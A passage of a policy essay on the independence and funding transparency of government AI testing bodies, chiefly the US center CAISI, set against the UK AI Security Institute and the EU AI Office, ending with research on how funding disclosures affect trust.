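In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then called CAISI, but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had already clashed that year, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and the administration designated it a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had changed its mind, but gave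 no reason.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that defends critical infrastructure to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, and some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the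 *Journal* that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The center still published some work during the pause. In July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On 23 July it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training. ABC News therefore overstated the pause when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

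The list includes no report since June devoted to an American model, but such reports were already rare. The most recent one appears to be a joint test with the British institute, from when both were still called AI Safety Institutes. The pause may have blocked reports the center was preparing, but the center had no regular public series on American models to interrupt.

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. An unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

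Members of both parties wrote to the administration. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's cybersecurity work but asked it to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for removing both directors, blocking reports and deleting documents about testing agreements with companies. In May the department had taken down a web page about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Khanna treats Fall's departure as a dismissal, which the department's account does not support.

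Khanna also complained that the center's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration had told the center in its AI Action Plan to research both and to publish the results "as appropriate". That phrase allows officials to publish nothing, so dropping the subject from public reports did not clearly break the instruction.

The center became CAISSI in the autumn. In September Trump had ordered every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). So the new name is probably weak evidence of what the White House thought of this particular office.

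In October, the news site The Information reported a plan for a more consequential change. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes that story, which relied on unnamed officials. One of them said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the same arrangement.

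Fall's resignation, Raman's acting role, the executive order and the reports on Chinese models are all on the public record. The accounts of who ordered the pause, why Burns left and who now supervises the staff come from unnamed sources. Several news organizations have reported parts of the story, which makes it more credible, but some were summarizing one another. Nobody has published a written order to stop releasing reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause exempted Chinese models from the start or whether it has ended.

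### Closer to the president

Critics of the move toward the White House fear that officials there will alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Their concern is reasonable even if they find no falsified report. A political adviser who sees a draft early can ask for another month of checking, and by then the developer may have released the model, so accurate results would come too late to influence the launch.

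Others told the Associated Press that the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being nearer to the president. Its position inside NIST had given it little influence. Transformer reports that the center played only a minor role in the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall received a technical briefing, and the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended on senior figures such as the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. If the center's staff had worked near those officials, their results might have had more influence.

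Britain's example suggests that a monitor can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has been publishing detailed results on American models that the US center has not published. But the British government does not have to regulate or defend the companies that make those models as the American government does. A report that embarrasses OpenAI does much less political damage to a British minister than to an American president who has promised that the country will lead in AI.

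Security is also a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help a criminal repeat the attack. It could explain why officials left out particular methods, or the results for an unreleased model. But it is a poor explanation for withholding every summary of how a released American model performed, because the center published cyberattack results for Kimi K3, with averages for American models, while it was supposedly holding back its reviews.

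### What the budget explains

The center's small budget explains some of its weakness. With a $10 million appropriation, it cannot hire enough people to become hard to ignore, and its staff have little protection if a new group takes over their work. But removing Burns and pausing the reports did not require cutting that budget. The administration was asking Congress for nearly three times as much money for the center at the time, so a president can apparently want a larger monitor that says less in public.

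A different payer would not have prevented this. If developers had paid for the center through a levy, the commerce secretary would still have chosen its director. A separate fund could have paid private evaluators to publish their own tests, though it could not have forced the center to release its reports.

Congress could use its control of the money to protect a monitor as well as to restrain it. Appropriations acts often forbid agencies to spend money on particular activities. One could bar the Commerce Department from using its funds to delay a finished CAISI report by more than 60 days, unless the secretary certifies that releasing it would endanger security. The restriction would cost almost nothing to administer, but it would last only as long as the appropriation, and the president would have to sign the act.

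Three earlier American cases help separate the effect of money from the effect of appointments. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office so that neither side could easily control its conclusions. Congress still ended the office's funding, about $22 million a year, after Republicans won both chambers in 1994 with a promise to shrink government. The office closed in September 1995. Supporters of the closure said the office was slow and duplicated other work, while the office's defenders suspected that some members disliked its findings, including earlier skeptical reports on missile defense.

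Congress closed the office but never repealed the law that created it. The bills to write CAISSI into law would therefore leave it exposed to the same kind of closure. The case is also a warning to people who would move AI monitoring from the president's control to the legislature's.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules on loans and credit cards, has the opposite arrangement. Congress lets the bureau take its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, without an annual vote. A group representing payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's requirement that spending follow from an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two, holding that a law meets the requirement if it specifies a source of public money and the purpose of the spending. Congress could therefore give an AI monitor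 a standing source of income.

In February 2025, Trump dismissed the bureau's director, which an earlier ruling had let presidents do at will. Russell Vought, who took over soon afterward as acting director, told most of the staff to stop work. He also turned down the next payment available from the Federal Reserve, saying the bureau did not need it. That summer, Congress nearly halved the cap on the bureau's funding. An AI monitor funded the same way would be protected from a late budget, but its testing would still depend on having a director willing to spend money on it.

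### The *Slaughter* ruling

For most of the last century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, usually by creating a commission whose members served fixed, overlapping terms and whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without alleging any of those faults. The president won the case that followed, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

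The ruling doesn't affect the current head of CAISI, because no law protected that job and the commerce secretary could already replace the director for any reason. But the ruling weakens a design that Congress might otherwise have chosen for a stronger monitor. Suppose Congress created a commission of five AI experts with staggered five-year terms and one appointment each year. Under the old rule, a new president would normally need about three years to choose a majority, but a president who can remove members at will could do it in a day.

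The Court had indicated before the ruling that it regards the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI agency would have trouble claiming the same exception. An agency with power to license auditors or punish developers would be especially likely to count as part of the executive branch, under the president's control. Congress has more freedom in how it sets up a body that only gathers information and advises legislators, so in the United States a monitor may be easier to keep independent if it lacks powers that some people want it to have, such as the power to demand access to models.

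### A separate legal identity for the British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government planned a law on the most advanced AI models. It would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Two years later, the institute is still part of the science department and still tests models by agreement with developers.

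The UK institute's position within government makes it easy for a minister to redirect. In February 2025, without a vote in Parliament, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change attracted less suspicion than the American one four months later, perhaps because the institute kept its leaders and continued to publish, although the British minister had at least as much power over the institute as the American minister had over its US equivalent.

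"Arm's length" covers several legal forms, and some offer more protection than others. An executive agency has its own chief executive and accounts but remains legally part of its department, so turning the institute into one would add little protection. A non-departmental public body usually has its own legal identity, employs its own staff and answers to a board. If Parliament also set out the institute's duties in law, a minister would normally have to change the law before removing biological weapons from its work.

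The best British model may be the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Chancellors have an interest in those forecasts because a pessimistic one can wreck a budget. A 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its job and requires it to produce forecasts whether or not the chancellor will like them. The Treasury funds the office but cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a House of Commons committee.

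When the department still sets the budget, legal separation protects a monitor better from quiet pressure than from cuts the government is willing to make openly. If the AI institute were legally separate, the science department could still cut its £66 million budget by £10 million after an awkward report, and the institute would have no right to refuse. But it could still publish the report, keep its director and tell Parliament how the cut had affected its testing. Its staff are now civil servants inside the department with a duty to serve ministers, so they would find it harder to complain in public.

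Separation would also have drawbacks. The institute would need a board and its own finance, legal and personnel staff, which would leave less money for testing. The process could distract its managers for a year or more. The institute might lose some of the influence that comes from being inside government. Leung's double role would be harder to defend in a body that was supposed to be independent of the prime minister. The institute would also need new arrangements for sharing secrets with the intelligence agencies.

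### What protection would cost

A fixed term for the director is the simplest protection. In Britain, Parliament could enforce it by requiring a committee's consent to a dismissal. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not stop a president from ending a term early, but it could demand advance notice and reasons, as it does for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. Even this might not protect a director. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without the 30 days' notice that the law requires, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The drawback of a fixed term is that a monitor may be stuck with a weak director. Five years is a long time in AI, and someone who was an excellent choice when models could barely write software might be the wrong person now.

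A duty to publish would have made the most difference to the events of June. The law could require the center to release a summary within a set period after each test, with sensitive details in a classified annex for Congress. If officials withheld a summary, they would have to record the decision. For example, if the center tested 12 models in a year and published nine summaries, the public would know that three were missing, and a congressional committee could ask about them in private.

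Developers might dislike this enough to stop volunteering their models. At present, a company can let the center examine an unreleased model without much worry that its customers will see the results. The law could reduce the problem by counting the deadline from the model's release, but then the public would learn nothing about a dangerous model that the company was using internally. Officials could also avoid the duty by never declaring a test finished, so the law would need to count the deadline from the day the center received the model.

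Funding for several years at a time would let the center publish an unwelcome result without worrying about the next budget, but it would also shield poor work. It would not have helped Burns. Congress should probably treat multi-year funding as a way to keep staff, and rely on other rules to protect their findings.

Some lawmakers want to change who supervises the center. The broader bill that Obernolte drafted with Trahan would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act only calls for a study of moving it to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers, Transformer also reports, have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. One argument for leaving Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad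 news about a growing industry. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience handling secrets. But it has its own agreements with AI companies, and a department used to secrecy may publish even less than Commerce does. A move would also use staff time, and the secretary of the new department would still answer to the president.

Congress could free the monitor from the president's supervision by having it report directly to Congress, as GAO does. The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. A testing laboratory built on that model could publish a report that both the White House and the Commerce Department disliked. But it could not easily license auditors or enforce rules, because the Supreme Court does not let officials under Congress's control carry out the law. Developers would also have less reason to cooperate with an office that has no say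 in executive decisions about their products.

A new AI laboratory would also have to withstand attempts in Congress to cut its budget. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half while the agency was investigating whether the administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had voted. The final law left GAO's funding unchanged. GAO had the help of allies it had gained in both chambers over decades, but a new laboratory would start with very few.

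## What the public can find out about the money

People can object to a cut in a monitor's budget only if they know what the budget was. Published figures for the US center in fiscal year 2026 range from $10 million to $55 million. Most of the gap exists because people count different things, but some of it can't be explained from public documents.

### What the US center had to spend in 2026

Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of that for the center. That left at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in NIST. A March presentation by NIST (2026) shows that the agency divides its AI work between the center and the much older Information Technology Laboratory. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, incorrectly credited the center with the whole $55 million and called it the largest allocation in the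 center's history.

People who know the subject well also omit or change the words that mark an amount as a minimum or a maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told House appropriators in April that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to the center, when that was the maximum. In a statement on the same spending bill, ARI described the $55 million as "up to" that amount, when it was the minimum. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reports that Congress set the same limit for the institute in fiscal 2024, when it gave NIST "up to $10 million".

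NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for AI in 2026, but its tables have no line for the center. NIST probably stayed within the limit, even though the text puts the center's "base" for 2027 at $11 million. A base is the current year's funding plus expected cost increases, and NIST added $947,000 of those to its AI line. That $947,000, $10 million and the requested expansion of $16.053 million add up to exactly $27 million, the total NIST gives for the center. So NIST seems to have assumed that the center would get its full $10 million in 2026.

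The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which added half of the center's $10 million modernization loan. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, the project began in July 2024, the fund has paid out the full loan, and NIST has obligated $6,229,842 of it (legally committed the money, for example by signing a contract). The page is undated, so it does not show how much of the loan NIST used in fiscal 2026. NIST's budget submission records a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, the agency that houses the fund, and no such transfer in 2026. The 2025 transfer may have been part of the loan, but the submission does not identify it.

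It is reasonable to assume an even split of the loan, since NIST could spend in 2026 what it had received earlier. But if the $3.8 million the fund lists as uncommitted was the amount left when the fiscal year began, the center had at most $13.8 million from these two sources, not $15 million. NIST may also have to make repayments in later years. The fund lists repayment at 20%, which could mean that NIST has repaid $2 million, or a fifth of some smaller amount it owes.

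Money left over from earlier years also makes the spending harder to trace. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and obligated only $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to obligate $70.0 million, about $14 million more than its new appropriation for AI. According to a June 2025 presentation by Szakal, NIST had lost roughly 420 employees by May 2025, which may help explain why it obligated so little that year. Some of the leftover money may have belonged to the center, but the submission gives only the total for all of NIST's AI work.

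| Figure for fiscal 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most NIST could give the center from that year's appropriation |
| $13.8 million | The same, plus the part of the loan shown as uncommitted on an undated page |
| $15 million | The same $10 million, plus half of the loan |
| $55 million | The least NIST had to spend on all its AI work |
| $56.0 million | NIST's own figure for its AI appropriation |
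| $70.0 million | What NIST expected to obligate on AI, including money from earlier years |

NIST's spending plan was supposed to settle how much of the $10 million the center would get. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office review the plan, Congress approves it, and NIST then receives the funds, according to a diagram in the 2025 presentation. The law called for the 2026 plan by early March, but minutes of a meeting that month show that NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve it (NIST, 2026).

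Gates and Szakal again listed the plan as under executive review in their June 2026 presentation. This is weaker evidence of a delay than it seems, because the entry is on a timeline of the budget year and repeats the wording of their March timeline, which they may not have updated. The June slides do not show an approved plan, with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also publishes the approvals that let agencies draw on their appropriations. The April record from OMB (2026) shows $75.8 million carried over from earlier years, but it covers NIST's whole research account, so it does not show how much went to the center.

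NIST gives far more detail about the $16 million it has requested for the center than about the money the center already has. It lists 34 new positions by job title, grade and salary. Pay and benefits would take $5.1 million of the increase and research contracts another $3.0 million. NIST also sets a target of eight published evaluations of leading models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. A similar table for 2026 would answer most of the questions above. Until NIST publishes one, the center's funds are best described as up to $10 million in new money, plus an unknown part of a $10 million loan and possibly some leftover money.

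### What £66 million covers in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a larger and simpler figure on its website, £66 million in funding per financial year. The website does not specify which year this covers, or whether it is a budget or actual spending. The two can differ a lot for a body that is hiring quickly, as NIST's AI spending in 2025 shows.

The institute also says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, which could come from its own budget, from partners or from both. The Alignment Project, its fund for outside research, includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so taxpayers do not supply all the money the institute helps distribute. If the institute paid all £15 million itself over three years, grants would use £5 million a year and leave £61 million a year for everything else.

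Computing is even harder to value. The institute has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers. A useful account would give the hours the institute used and what they cost. For example, if it used 2% of a system that cost £100 million a year to own and run, its share of the cost would be £2 million a year.

A British reader who wants more than the website offers can try several kinds of public record. Each one answers a different question.

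The science department's annual accounts are the best source for what the department spent, because they are audited. But the institute is part of the department and has no accounts of its own, and the department's accounts group spending under broad headings. A member of Parliament can ask a minister in writing how much the institute spent in a particular year. If the question asks about "funding" instead of spending, the minister may give the budget again. Ministers can also decline to answer if finding the information would cost too much.

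Every month, government departments publish their payments above £25,000, with the name of each supplier. Somebody could add up the payments to a company known to build tests for the institute. The total would leave out salaries and small purchases, and it might include payments for work the company did for another team in the department.

Contract notices can overstate spending, because they usually give the most that a contract could be worth over its whole life. If the institute signed a three-year contract worth up to £3 million and ordered £600,000 of work in the first year, the notice would show £3 million and the payments data would show £600,000. Both figures would be correct, but adding them together would count the same work twice.

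A freedom-of-information request can fill some of the gaps. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply, and a department can refuse a request that would take too long to answer. A request for every invoice since 2023 would probably fail for that reason. It would be better to ask for the institute's spending in 2025–26 on staff, computing, contracts and grants, because its managers almost certainly have those four figures.

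### An office inside the European Commission

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. Its officials' salaries fall under the Commission's administrative spending, while money for contracts and research can come from wider programs such as Digital Europe, which funds digital technology across the EU. The EU budget is very detailed, but it is organized by these headings and programs rather than by office. Most of Digital Europe has nothing to do with testing dangerous models, so treating its whole AI budget as the office's would repeat the mistake people make with NIST's $55 million.

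The Commission does publish the office's staff numbers, which allow a rough estimate of staff costs. If each of its 125 staff cost €120,000 to €160,000 a year, including overheads, the office would spend €15 million to €20 million a year on them. This excludes any other spending, and it includes lawyers and policy officials, who do work that a pure testing body would not.

The public can trace some of the rest through tenders. The Commission advertises larger contracts in the EU's online procurement journal, usually with an estimated value, and later publishes the winner. It also runs a public database of the companies and organizations that receive EU money. Someone could build a list of the office's outside suppliers by searching the journal and the database for AI safety testing. Multi-year contracts would need the same care as in Britain, because an €8 million contract over four years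 comes to €2 million a year, or less if the Commission doesn't order all the work the contract allows.

The Commission has to be more exact about the cost of supervising large online platforms than about the cost of the AI Office, because it charges the platforms for their supervision and must report the cost every year. The AI Office's money comes from the general EU budget, so the Commission doesn't have to justify a yearly charge. Anyone can still ask for internal documents under the EU's access rules, which normally require an answer within 15 working days.

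### NIST's planned grants and RAND

The first public argument about the US center's money was about who would receive some of it, so an accurate total would not have settled it. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about planned research grants connected to the new institute.

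The committee had learned of the plan six weeks earlier. According to a spokeswoman for Lucas, quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November that they intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the grants at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

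The lawmakers complained about the lack of transparency and competition. They also criticized the quality of AI safety research, saying outside groups often kept their evidence secret and disagreed on basic definitions. They did not name the groups that were to get the money, but two people who knew of the plan, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, told the reporter anonymously that RAND was one of them. The letter cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, which fits their account but does not confirm it. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved.

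A NIST spokesperson responded publicly that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made", but would not say whether NIST had told the committee about RAND on 2 November. The committee's account and NIST's could both have been accurate if NIST had changed its plans after the committee objected, or if officials had described an intention that nobody had yet approved.

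Part of the objection was about RAND's own donors. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that has supported many effective altruist causes. RAND staff had also contributed heavily to the executive order that gave NIST its new AI duties. Neither fact shows that RAND would have done poor work, and NIST had good reasons to want outside experts because it was short of money and staff. But a complete account of NIST's spending would not have revealed either connection. To reveal them, NIST would also have had to publish its reasons for choosing RAND and ask RAND to disclose its other funders in the field.

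NIST might have avoided much of the dispute by issuing a notice before the 17 November session that named the two groups, listed the proposed sums and explained why it was skipping a competition. If it had not yet decided, it could have published the criteria and invited other groups to apply.

### What a monitor can reasonably keep private

Freedom-of-information laws in the United States, Britain and the EU all have exemptions for national security, confidential business information and personal privacy, though the rules differ. Any of these exemptions can justify leaving something out of a monitor's accounts.

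A detailed list of contracts could help an enemy. If a monitor reported paying a laboratory $2 million for its first test of whether models can help make a particular nerve agent, readers would learn that the government had not been able to test for this before. The monitor can instead include the $2 million in a published total for biological and chemical testing, or combine it with other secret work under a single heading. Governments already do this with much more sensitive spending. The United States has published the total for its national intelligence program every year since 2007, and Britain publishes combined accounts for its intelligence agencies.

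Companies also have information they want to keep secret. Competitors would know that a release was near if they saw an entry showing that a developer gave a monitor ten days with a new model in March. The date is much less useful to them after the release, so the monitor could wait until then to publish the number of days. A cloud company might not want customers to know the discount it gave the government, so the monitor could report the number of computing hours and their value at list price.

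Developers have accepted that kind of disclosure elsewhere. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) reports that the White House published what companies had pledged to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI for scientific research. The 11 partners promised $2.4 billion in computing and technical support, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. If companies let the government announce pledges that large, it is hard to see why the value of the much smaller help they give a monitor should be secret.

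Staff who test for bioweapons or cyberattacks may be targets for foreign spies, and junior employees can fairly ask to keep their names out of the news. The salary table in NIST's 2027 request shows how to report their pay without naming them. It includes two senior cyber offense specialists, one at $143,913 and the other at $169,279. A monitor with only a few such people could group them with other technical staff, so that colleagues and spies could not match a salary to a person. But the public needs to know who the directors and grant panel members are, because they make decisions about public money.

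Even a published total can let readers work out a confidential amount by subtraction. Suppose a monitor reports receiving $3 million of free computing from three suppliers and names two of them, which gave $1 million and $1.5 million. Anyone can calculate that the third gave $500,000. If that supplier has a legitimate reason for secrecy, the monitor should report only the combined amount for all three until the reason expires. This would not justify hiding whether the US center received $4 million or $10 million in 2026, because an attacker would learn almost nothing about the center's tests from that figure.

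### A model yearly disclosure

A monitor could publish everything the public needs in a few pages within six months of the end of each financial year. Most importantly, the statement should separate the money the monitor was allowed to spend from the money it spent. For the US center, the 2026 statement would begin with the $10 million limit, then show what NIST assigned to the center, what it added from the loan and earlier years, what the center spent, and what was left. In-kind help should have its own section so that readers don't add the list price of free computing to a cash budget.

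For each gift or free service, the statement should name the giver and describe any conditions, including limits on publishing results. It should also give the dates, so readers can see whether a developer made a gift while the monitor was testing its model. If the monitor withholds an amount, it should say why and give the date when it will reconsider.

The table compares this model with what the three bodies publish now. "Partly" means the body, or the government department above it, publishes some of the information. A dash means the official documents discussed in this section do not show whether the information is published.

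| Item | What the yearly statement should give | US center | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money voted or assigned | Amount, year, and whether it is a minimum, maximum or fixed sum | Partly: a maximum of $10 million | Partly: £66 million, year not stated | Partly: wider budget headings |
| Money spent | Pay, computing, contracts, grants and leftovers | Partly: total for all NIST's AI work | — | — |
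| Gifts and loans | Source, amount, dates and conditions | Partly: the modernization loan | Partly: some Alignment Project donors and sums | — |
| Free computing | Supplier, hours and list price | — | Partly: Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project | — |
| Model access | Developer, model, days of access and limits on publishing | Partly: some agreements announced | Partly: some models named in test reports | — |
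| Seconded staff | Number, home employer and who pays them | — | — | — |
| Grants | Recipient, amount, reasons for the choice and who made it | — | Partly: 60 Alignment Project grants and how the institute chose them | Partly: the Commission's general databases |
| Conflicts of interest | Relevant investments and outside jobs of senior staff and advisers, and decisions they stayed out of | — | Partly: rules for Alignment Project applications | — |

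The line for conflicts of interest should cover current interests as well as past jobs. UK AISI's website describes its leaders' careers, including senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these descriptions don't show whether any of them still hold shares in a developer. A short entry for each senior official and adviser would be enough, including for those with nothing to declare.

Producing the statement should cost little, since a monitor needs most of these records to manage its budget. The US center could start with one page for fiscal 2026 showing how much of the $10 million it received and how much of the loan it used. Obernolte's bill would already require a yearly report to Congress that includes the center's budget, so Congress would only need to add the missing items and require the center to publish the unclassified part.

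## Whether disclosing funding makes a monitor more credible

Supporters of open accounts argue that readers who know who paid for a test can treat its result with suitable suspicion, and that managers may turn down a gift they could not defend if they know it will become public. Critics reply that disclosure leaves the reader to deal with the conflict of interest. Someone who learns that a developer paid for a test still doesn't know whether the result is wrong, or by how much, and the evaluator has the same reason as before to please the developer. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every policy meant to limit conflicts of interest included disclosure, however much the policies differed otherwise.

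Researchers have tested parts of both views in experiments with doctors, economists and people playing guessing games. None of these experiments involved AI testing, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would react to a monitor disclosing its funding.

### How readers react to a named funder

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and colleagues sent 503 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether a trial's methods were strong, middling or weak, and whether the summary gave no funding source, named NIH, or named a company and said the lead author was a consultant to it. Doctors rated their confidence in the result and their willingness to prescribe the drug. On both measures, the odds of a higher score were about twice as high when the summary named NIH as when it named a company, according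 to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*

The quality of the trial mattered more than its funder. Strong methods multiplied the odds of a higher confidence score by five or six compared with weak ones. But the funder also affected the scores for rigor, even though the researchers varied the methods and the funder separately. Some of the gap may reflect respect for NIH, which rejects most applications, and some may come from the lead author's consulting work. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of company money.

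An earlier experiment, *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), found a similar reaction. Hospital clinicians read one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study, and those who read the version with several disclosed conflicts of interest rated it 31% less credible.

Two later trials found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used summaries of 75 real industry-funded drug trials, all favorable to the drug. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary each, with no funding statement, with the funder's name, or with the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest. Compared with summaries that had no funding statement, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was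 0.2 points higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the conflicts were also listed. Chance could explain both differences. The trial was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a study of a fictional antipsychotic. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one, again a difference that chance could explain. Yet they strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results. The study's result affected their ratings more than the disclosure did. They rated its credibility 5.10 when the new drug did no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it did better.

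So a funding statement does not reliably make expert readers more skeptical, even when they believe funding matters. The results may conflict because the French and Dutch doctors each read a single summary and did not know what the researchers were testing, while the American doctors read three summaries whose funding statements could differ. People reading a monitor's report are probably more like the French and Dutch doctors, since they will usually see one report with a funding statement near the end.

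### Control over the data

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) showed nine research findings to economists and a representative sample of the American public, and asked how far they believed each one. They then revealed a possible conflict of interest and asked how it changed respondents' trust. On average, trust fell by 28%.

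The amount of money made little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and one of $1 million by 44%. Control over the data could matter more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right.

These percentages are rough. Respondents answered in words, and Barrios and colleagues counted "seriously" as a 50% change and "somewhat" as 20%. They also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and only 8% to 18% of the economists replied. The contrast between keeping and waiving the right of review is more convincing than either figure alone, because the researchers randomly varied whether the right was kept or waived.

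For an AI monitor, this suggests that the terms of access to a model may matter more to readers than a modest gift. A tax-funded monitor could publish complete financial accounts without disclosing that a developer has the right to block its report. Developers have a fair claim to see a draft, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving them a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The monitor should therefore disclose whether a developer can only comment or can also delay or stop publication.

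Disclosure can also help a monitor with no conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than one without a conflict. Trust falls by only 28% when a conflict is disclosed, because readers already suspect some papers before they see any disclosure. Suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 100 to a reader, a conflicted one is worth 61, and the reader expects 39% of papers to be conflicted, the share that Barrios and colleagues found in one leading economics journal. A paper with no funding statement is then worth the weighted average, about 85. Learning of a conflict lowers that to 61, a fall of 28%, while a believable statement that there is no conflict raises it to 100.

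The statement has to be believable, though, and only 2% of the economists thought their profession disclosed its conflicts properly. An honest monitor may gain little by declaring that it has no conflicts if readers assume that everyone would say the same.

Polls about who should test AI are also hard to interpret, because someone who says they trust "an independent institute" may be imagining one that takes no company money. A more useful poll would describe the same institute to everyone, then randomly vary whether taxpayers, a levy on the industry or a single developer paid for it, and whether the developer could review its reports.

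### What advisers do once they have disclosed

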